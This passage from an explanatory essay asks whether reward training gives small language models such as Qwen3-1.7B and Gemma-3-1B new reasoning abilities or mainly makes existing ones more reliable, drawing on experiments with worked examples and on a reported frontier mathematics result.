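| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | None | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 50.0% |

All these models could do each operation almost perfectly on its own. Without worked examples, Qwen never produced a complete solution on the test problems and learned nothing from the reward. With 100 examples, it sometimes succeeded, and training then raised both measures. With 300, it could already solve most of the problems, so most of the gain was in reliability.

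Gemma improved without any worked examples, although it had at first solved none of the test problems. Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough to start the improvement, so Gemma may not be an exception. A pass@64 of zero can therefore be misleading when the test covers only 150 problems.

This suggests that the effect of reward training depends on what the base model can already do, which would resolve much of the dispute. If the model already solves a problem fairly often, training mainly makes it more reliable, as Yue and colleagues found. If it knows the parts of a solution but very rarely combines them, training can make the full solution routine. If it never combines them during training, it produces no correct answers to reward. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that complex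 abilities can develop from simpler tasks that a model can already solve. Qu's experiments used tiny artificial tasks, so they don't show which of these cases applies to a large model working on real mathematics.

Rare methods in the training mix matter here, even if they barely affect its average quality. A method that only a few experts ever described may be common enough to appear in some of the model's attempts, and the reward can then make it the usual one. If a threshold like the one Gu and colleagues found kept the model from learning the method, more attempts would be unlikely to help. A developer could instead add a few worked examples, as Qu did, or fine-tune the model on solutions from a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, unlike reward training, expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

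### Mathematics at the frontier

The most capable systems now do mathematics that hardly any of the people whose writing fills the web could do. According to Quanta Magazine, an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in May 2026. A system trained on human text can therefore produce work far better than the typical text in its training data, though a single success doesn't show how often it can do so.

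The result also doesn't show how much checkable rewards contributed. They may well have helped, but so may the model's size, its pretraining data, examples from other models, or the time it has to work on each problem. Isolating the effect of the reward would require comparing a leading model with the same model just before reward training, using the same number of attempts for each. Yue and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but with open models of at most 32 billion parameters.
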